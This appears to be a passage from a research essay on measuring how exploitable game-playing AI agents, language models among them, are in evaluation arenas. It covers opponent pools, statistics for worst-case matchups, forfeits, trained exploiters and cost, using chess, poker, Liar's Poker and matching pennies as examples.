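A pool needs opponents that play differently, and their results show this better than their replies do. If two agents score about the same against every opponent, the second adds little to the pool, even if its text looks different. *MINDGAMES* calls for "broader and more systematically varied opponent pools" than any team had used for training, and testing needs them too. The opponents don't all have to be language models. One MindGames team reported winning 78% of its Blotto games with a network of 6.8 million parameters, which takes very little compute to run.

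Some members of the pool should be specialists that beat a strong agent and lose to nearly everyone else. The rock-paper-scissors pool includes a similar bot, Antiflatbot, though its author designed it to beat a weak bot, Flatbot3. Antiflatbot's average of −648 is the lowest of all 43 bots, so an arena that removed its lowest-rated entrants would drop it first. The arena would do better to judge a potential member by its best result against any rated agent. Games against specialists shouldn't count towards an agent's average, though, since every agent except the target would win them easily.

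Copies need the opposite treatment because they distort the average without changing the worst matchup. The simplest remedy is to limit each team to one or two entries, which would have prevented In2AI from taking seven of the top ten places in a MindGames ranking. To accept more entries per team, an arena can split the weight of one entry among similar ones, as Nash averaging does for exact copies.

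Some opponents should also stay hidden. The drop from 220 points to between 120 and 130 in rock-paper-scissors shows how much a score can depend on familiar opponents. But outsiders can't verify results from games against hidden opponents, so an arena could publish each one when retiring it and add a new one in its place.

None of these opponents replaces a new exploiter for each rated agent, because a fixed pool contains only opponents that existed before the agent did. Old exploiters are still worth keeping, since a new agent may share an old weakness, but they can fail to exploit it, as the KataGo exploiter usually did against Leela Zero. The arena should run a new search against each agent, with the same method and budget every time, and add the resulting exploiter to the pool. This is in effect the double-oracle loop, with developers supplying the agents.

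### Cost and realism

An obvious objection to adding exploiters is that testing a language model against a large pool already takes a lot of computation. Each size of Chinchilla played ten matches against each of 43 bots, which takes 430,000 calls to the model. Most of the computation goes into the rated agent's moves, so an exploiter that needs few practice games requires much less of it than one that needs a million.

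Having a language model write the exploiter as a program might help. In the version by Hennes and colleagues that allows up to ten revisions per program, 20 repetitions of the loop need at most about 220 calls to write and revise the programs, which then need very little compute to play. Their language model usually responded to other programs, whose code it could read or summarise. A language agent has no such code, so the model writing the exploiter would have to work from records of the agent's games, and nobody has shown how well that works.

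Exploiters can also learn from recorded choices, as Foster's did in matching pennies. Forty replies per prompt were enough to show that two open models, Gemma and Nemotron, remained exploitable even when they could use a randomizer. An opponent that knew their exact probabilities would gain at least 6% against Gemma and 9% against Nemotron. Such an opponent might have gained nothing against Qwen, the third open model, which also had 40 replies per prompt, or against the three commercial models, which had only 10. An arena with a small budget could collect more games from its few highest-rated agents and build exploiters only for those, since people are most likely to rely on them.

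The other objection is that real opponents don't have a copy of the agent or millions of practice games. This is often true, which is a good reason to state what each exploiter knew and how much it practised. An exploiter that saw only the agent's moves is relevant to almost any use, while one that read the agent's probabilities is relevant mainly where the model is public or might leak. But a search can succeed without inside knowledge. The opponents that Lanctot and colleagues trained against the bots saw only the moves in each match and still won a third more than the best opponents in the pool, although they needed millions of matches of practice.

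An ordinary pool can also be unrealistic, because it can include bots that are easier to predict than almost anyone playing for money would be. The largest Chinchilla model earned two thirds of its average score against six of the 43 bots, including one that always plays rock and one that repeats rock, paper and scissors in order.

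## Reporting the worst case alongside the rating

A single rating per agent reveals little about exploitability, even when the pool is well chosen. A leaderboard could also show the result of every pairing, the worst matchup with an interval, the number of games that ended in forfeits, and a score against an exploiter trained on a stated budget. An arena can get the first three from games it has already run and a few additional ones, but the exploiter score requires a new experiment.

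### The table of pairings

A head-to-head matrix has a row and a column for every agent, and each cell gives one agent's score against another. Each cell should also give the number of games, since a score of 30% over ten games is much less reliable than the same score over a thousand. Readers can use the matrix to calculate each agent's averaging gap, look for cycles, remove near-copies and give more weight to the opponents they expect to meet.

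Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues publish such matrices for chess and poker on Kaggle Game Arena, along with the game records. In the poker matrix, OpenAI's o3 had a losing record against only one model, GPT-5.2, and won 42% of those matches. But the matrix counts match wins, so people playing for money would learn more from a second matrix of chip margins.

### Why the lowest score looks too low

The lowest score in an agent's row is partly due to luck, so it may not identify the agent's worst matchup. The agent often scores lowest against the opponent it was unluckiest against.

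Game Arena's chess tournament had 11 models, so each met ten opponents, with 40 games per pairing. Suppose that an agent is exactly as good as all ten, and ignore draws. Its true score in every pairing is 50%, and the standard error of each observed score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points

The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the agent's lowest observed score should be about 50 − 1.54 × 7.9 = 38%. There is also a 76% chance that the agent will score 40% or less against at least one opponent. A reader would mistake these chance results for a bad matchup.

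The error shrinks with more games and grows with more opponents:

| Opponents, all truly even with the agent | Games against each | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 38% |
| 38 | 40 | 33% |
| 10 | 96 | 42% |
| 10 | 400 | 46% |

An arena that widened its pool from 11 agents to 39 would therefore make this agent look more exploitable, even if none of the new agents could beat it. The usual bootstrap, which draws random samples from the recorded games, doesn't remove the error. Each sample adds more random noise, so its lowest score tends to be even lower than the one in the recorded games.

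An arena can fix this by using separate games to choose the opponent and to measure the score. It can randomly split the games in each pairing into two halves, find the opponent against which the agent scored lowest in the first half, and report the agent's score against that opponent in the second. If the agent is evenly matched with every opponent, its score in the second half will average 50%, whichever opponent was chosen. Foster took the same precaution in matching pennies.

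Splitting has a smaller error in the opposite direction, because the first half may pick the wrong opponent. Suppose that one opponent holds the agent to 20% and the other nine are even with it. Twenty games per pairing pick out the right opponent about 88% of the time, and 40 games do so about 99% of the time. When the choice is wrong, the reported score is too high. On average, then,

lowest observed score ≤ true worst matchup ≤ score in separate games against the chosen opponent

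An arena that publishes both figures gives readers a rough idea of where the truth lies.

Twenty games are too few for a useful estimate, since the 95% interval for an even pairing is about 22 points either side. To get within 10 points, an arena needs

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 96 games

If the arena split each pairing's games in half, using one half to choose each model's worst opponent and the other to measure the model's score against that opponent, it would need 192 games per pairing, or 10,560 for the 11 chess models. It would do better to keep the 40-game round-robin, use all 40 games per pairing to choose each model's worst opponent, and then play 96 new games against that opponent only. This adds at most 1,056 games to the original 2,200.

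The new games can also give a lower bound on exploitability. If the agent scores 30% in them, the interval runs from about 21% to 39%. In a game whose value is ½, the agent's exploitability is then probably at least 0.11.

### Wins that the opponent gave away

At MindGames, 71 of the Corleone team's 73 wins in one ranking came from forfeits. An arena can show when wins depend on forfeits by reporting two scores for each agent, one for all its games and one that excludes games its opponents forfeited. Both scores should count the agent's own forfeits as losses, because an opponent may be able to provoke them.

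The second score shouldn't replace the first, because the winner's play is partly responsible for some forfeits. In Game Arena's chess games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted how often each model had to retry after proposing an illegal or unreadable move. The strongest Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. The number of retries a given model needed also varied between opponents and was closely related to the opponent's strength.

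In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. Models often failed when in check by proposing a move that left the king under attack. An opponent who steers the game into such positions deserves some credit for the resulting error.

Some software hides errors by substituting a legal move. In Game Arena's poker, a model that makes two illegal actions in a row automatically checks or folds. In its Werewolf games, a model loses its turn if the software repeatedly fails to read its replies. The game continues in both cases, so counting only forfeits would miss these errors. An arena should report how often it substitutes a move.

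### A score against a trained exploiter

The figures so far can correct for averaging across opponents, but they can't detect weaknesses that no opponent in the pool exploits. Finding those requires a search for opponents outside the pool.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2022) notes that computing an exact best response is infeasible in large games and that earlier approximations worked only for poker. It introduces a general method, ISMCTS-BR, and tests it in several games against various agents, including some based on AlphaZero.

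A learned best response is an exploiter trained against a frozen copy of the agent, as was done with KataGo and the Liar's Poker agent Solly. Dewey and colleagues, who built Solly, point out that the exploiter faces an ordinary single-player learning problem because its opponent isn't also learning, so a small neural network may be enough.

ISMCTS-BR adds a tree search to this training. ISMCTS stands for information-set Monte Carlo tree search. When cards or other facts are hidden, the search repeatedly fills them in at random, consistent with what the player has seen, and plays ahead from there. It groups the results by what a player could know in each position, so that the player can't choose moves using hidden information. To search against a particular agent, the exploiter also needs to know or predict how that agent would reply in positions that the real game never reaches, so it may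 need many more replies from the agent than the number of games suggests.

Any exploiter's score gives a lower bound on exploitability, though the bound has sampling error. In the two-player game, Solly lost 12 units per 100 hands to its exploiter, with a standard error of 3, so the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 18. If the game favours neither player, an arena could report that Solly loses at least 6 units per 100 hands to a best response.

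A search that finds no exploiter doesn't show that an agent is unexploitable. Dewey and colleagues had to set their exploiters' learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network, unusually high at 0.1. They explain that training could have stalled at a lower rate because the rewards in Liar's Poker are small. A researcher who used a more typical rate might have found no exploiter and concluded that Solly was safe. An arena should therefore report a failed search as "no exploiter found", along with the method and budget used, and never as zero exploitability.

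A single score also doesn't show how hard the weakness was to find. Suppose two agents each score 10% against their final exploiters, but one exploiter needed 500 practice games to reach that result and the other needed 500,000. Casual opponents may well discover the first weakness, while the second might take a research team to find. An arena can show this difference by plotting the agent's score against the number of practice games the exploiter has played, for example at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 games.

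Each point on the curve should come from new games against a saved copy of the exploiter. Choosing the copy that did best and reporting the same games would tend to overstate exploitability, just as choosing the worst matchup and reporting the same games does. Dewey and colleagues tested their exploiters every 5,000 training steps, with 1,000 rounds each time, and averaged the last ten tests. Over a million steps, that makes 200 tests per exploiter, enough to plot its results as it trained. Their published curve instead shows how exploitable Solly was at different stages of its own training.

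The budget means little without a statement of what the exploiter could see:

- With queries only, it can play the agent or send it prompts, and sees the replies.
- With logs, it can also study games that the agent played against others.
- With the weights, it can run a private copy, calculate the probability of every move and practise without limit.

An arena that can run only one search for the worst case should probably search by querying the model, since most outsiders can only query a commercial model. Foster tested three commercial models this way, with 2,160 game decisions from each in the main condition. Foster could also calculate an upper bound on an opponent's gains, because the game has only two actions and the prompts were fixed. An arena for chess or poker can't calculate such a bound.

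Even a test without an exploiter can give a warning of exploitability. Foster reports how often two separate replies by the same model to the same prompt agree. In one version of matching pennies, a player who mixes correctly would agree with itself half the time. With a randomizer available, Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with itself in 52% of pairs and Gemma 4 in 98%, so an opponent who had seen one of Gemma's choices could almost always predict the next. High agreement is harmless in games such as chess, where a player can safely repeat the best move, but in poker or Blotto it is an easily measured warning sign.

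### More than two players, and agents that adapt

In games with three or more players, an exploiter's score depends on who the other players are. The usual measure for such games, which *ApproxED* (2023) also uses, is how much a player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. This measure describes all the players' strategies together, so a report on one agent must specify who plays the other seats.

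Filling every other seat with copies of the agent is simple, and anyone can repeat it. Dewey and colleagues trained one exploiter for each of the three seats in Liar's Poker, each against two copies of Solly. They found no material difference between seats, which they could only know by testing each one.

The exploiter's winnings also differ from the agent's loss. An exploiter playing against two copies of Solly won about 0.25 units a round from the most experienced versions, so each copy lost only about 0.125 on average. An arena should publish the agent's loss as well, since that is what matters to the agent's owner.

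A further test would train two exploiters together against one agent. Opponents who coordinate can do damage that neither could do alone, as the three-player coin game in the first section showed. This test matters more for uses where opponents may collude, such as auctions, than for short games between strangers, who probably can't. In games with roles, such as Werewolf, an arena should also report the worst result for each role, because an agent that plays the werewolf well may play the seer badly.

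For agents that adapt during a match, exploitability should be measured over whole matches rather than single hands. In Game Arena's poker, a model sees up to 99 earlier hands, so its play in hand 80 depends on what its opponent did before. An exploiter could raise with poor cards for 50 hands, wait for the model to start calling more often, and then raise only with good ones. An exploiter trained on isolated hands would not learn this strategy, so it has to train on complete 100-hand episodes. The arena should also report scores for early and late hands separately.

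For the same reason, an arena that splits its games into halves must keep each episode within one half. Game Arena also deals every sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, so both deals should go in the same half. Otherwise the same lucky or unlucky cards could affect both the choice of opponent and the score.

Companies sometimes update models without changing their names, so an arena can either freeze a copy of the model for the test or give the test date and warn that the score may no longer apply. Some agents also remember earlier matches, so the arena should state whether it cleared the agent's memory between matches.

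### A sample report for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues place GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in the same top tier of their poker tournament, together with o3. A fuller report on the two would look like this:

| | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings, BB/100 (95% interval) | +46.6 (40 to 54) | +27.1 (15 to 39) |
| Opponents and hands | 9 opponents, 20,000 hands each | 9 opponents, 20,000 hands each |
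| Winning records | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Lowest share of matches won | 57% (about 47% to 67%) | 43% or lower |
| Worst matchup in chips, chosen and scored on separate hands | Not published | Not published |
| Illegal actions turned into checks or folds | Not published | Not published |
| Result against a strong outside program, BB/100 | Not tested | −60 ± 15.1 against GTO Wizard AI, with larger stacks |
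| Score against a trained exploiter, by budget and access | Not measured | Not measured |

The 43% for Grok 4 is an upper bound on its win rate against GPT-5.2, which won at least 57% of its matches against every opponent. The interval for GPT-5.2 assumes 200 matches per pairing, and it is wider than usual because 57% is the lowest of nine results. It includes 50%, so one of the nine models may have been GPT-5.2's equal in match wins.

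Anyone could fill in the chip row from the published hands, but its numbers would be uncertain. GPT-5.2's average over nine pairings has a margin of error of about 7 BB/100. For a single pairing, the margin of error should be roughly three times as large, or 21, and for Grok 4 it would be about 36. Even if Grok 4 truly won 27 BB/100 from every opponent, its lowest observed win rate would on average be close to zero. A negative number in that row would therefore need confirmation in new hands before anyone called it a weakness.

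Readers would learn most about exploitability from the exploiter row, which can't be filled in by analyzing the existing hands. None of the arenas discussed here publishes a score against an exploiter trained to beat one of its entrants. Dewey and colleagues publish one for Solly, in the same table as its results against people and language models, and they give the exploiter's training budget. The format is therefore practical for a small agent.

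### Ordinary opponents, patched weaknesses and cost

Many users will never meet an exploiter, and a worst-case figure could mislead them. Someone choosing a chess partner may reasonably prefer the agent with the higher average. This is a good reason to keep the rating, but users can choose better with both numbers.

Suppose that agent A scores 0.90 against ordinary opponents and 0.05 against an exploiter, while agent B scores 0.85 and 0.45. If a share q of opponents are exploiters, the expected scores are

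A: 0.90 − 0.85q

B: 0.85 − 0.40q

A is the better choice as long as fewer than one in nine opponents is an exploiter. In a friendly game the share of exploiters may be close to zero, but where money is at stake, exploiters will seek out A once they know how to beat it. Foster adds that many users may delegate decisions to the same model. An opponent could then use what it learns from one copy against the others, which gives it more reason to look for a weakness.

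Developers will also train against any exploiter that an arena releases. This is useful if it removes the weakness, but it makes the old exploiter's score a poor measure of the weaknesses that remain. KataGo, for example, learned to beat two exploiters and still lost to a third. An arena should therefore report the score against old exploiters separately from the result of a new search for weaknesses. It can publish the scores and the training method immediately, even if it withholds the exploiter for a while.

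Cost is the most serious difficulty for closed models, since every practice game requires paid replies. For this reason, Foster collected fewer replies from the commercial models than from the open ones. But a modest search need not cost much more than the tournament. Each poker model at Game Arena already played nine pairings of 20,000 hands, so an exploiter that used another 20,000 for practice and scoring would increase the model's share of the cost by about 11%, not counting the cost of the exploiter.

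Those 20,000 hands would cost $1,400 at the seven cents a hand given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6. If the last 5,000 were used for scoring, the margin of error for a model like GPT-5.2 would be about 42 BB/100, so the test could detect only large weaknesses. Local best response won more than 300 BB/100 from every competition program it faced, though it had access to their full strategies. Nobody knows whether 15,000 practice hands are enough to find a comparable weakness in a language model. An arena that tries this should publish the curve even if it stays flat.
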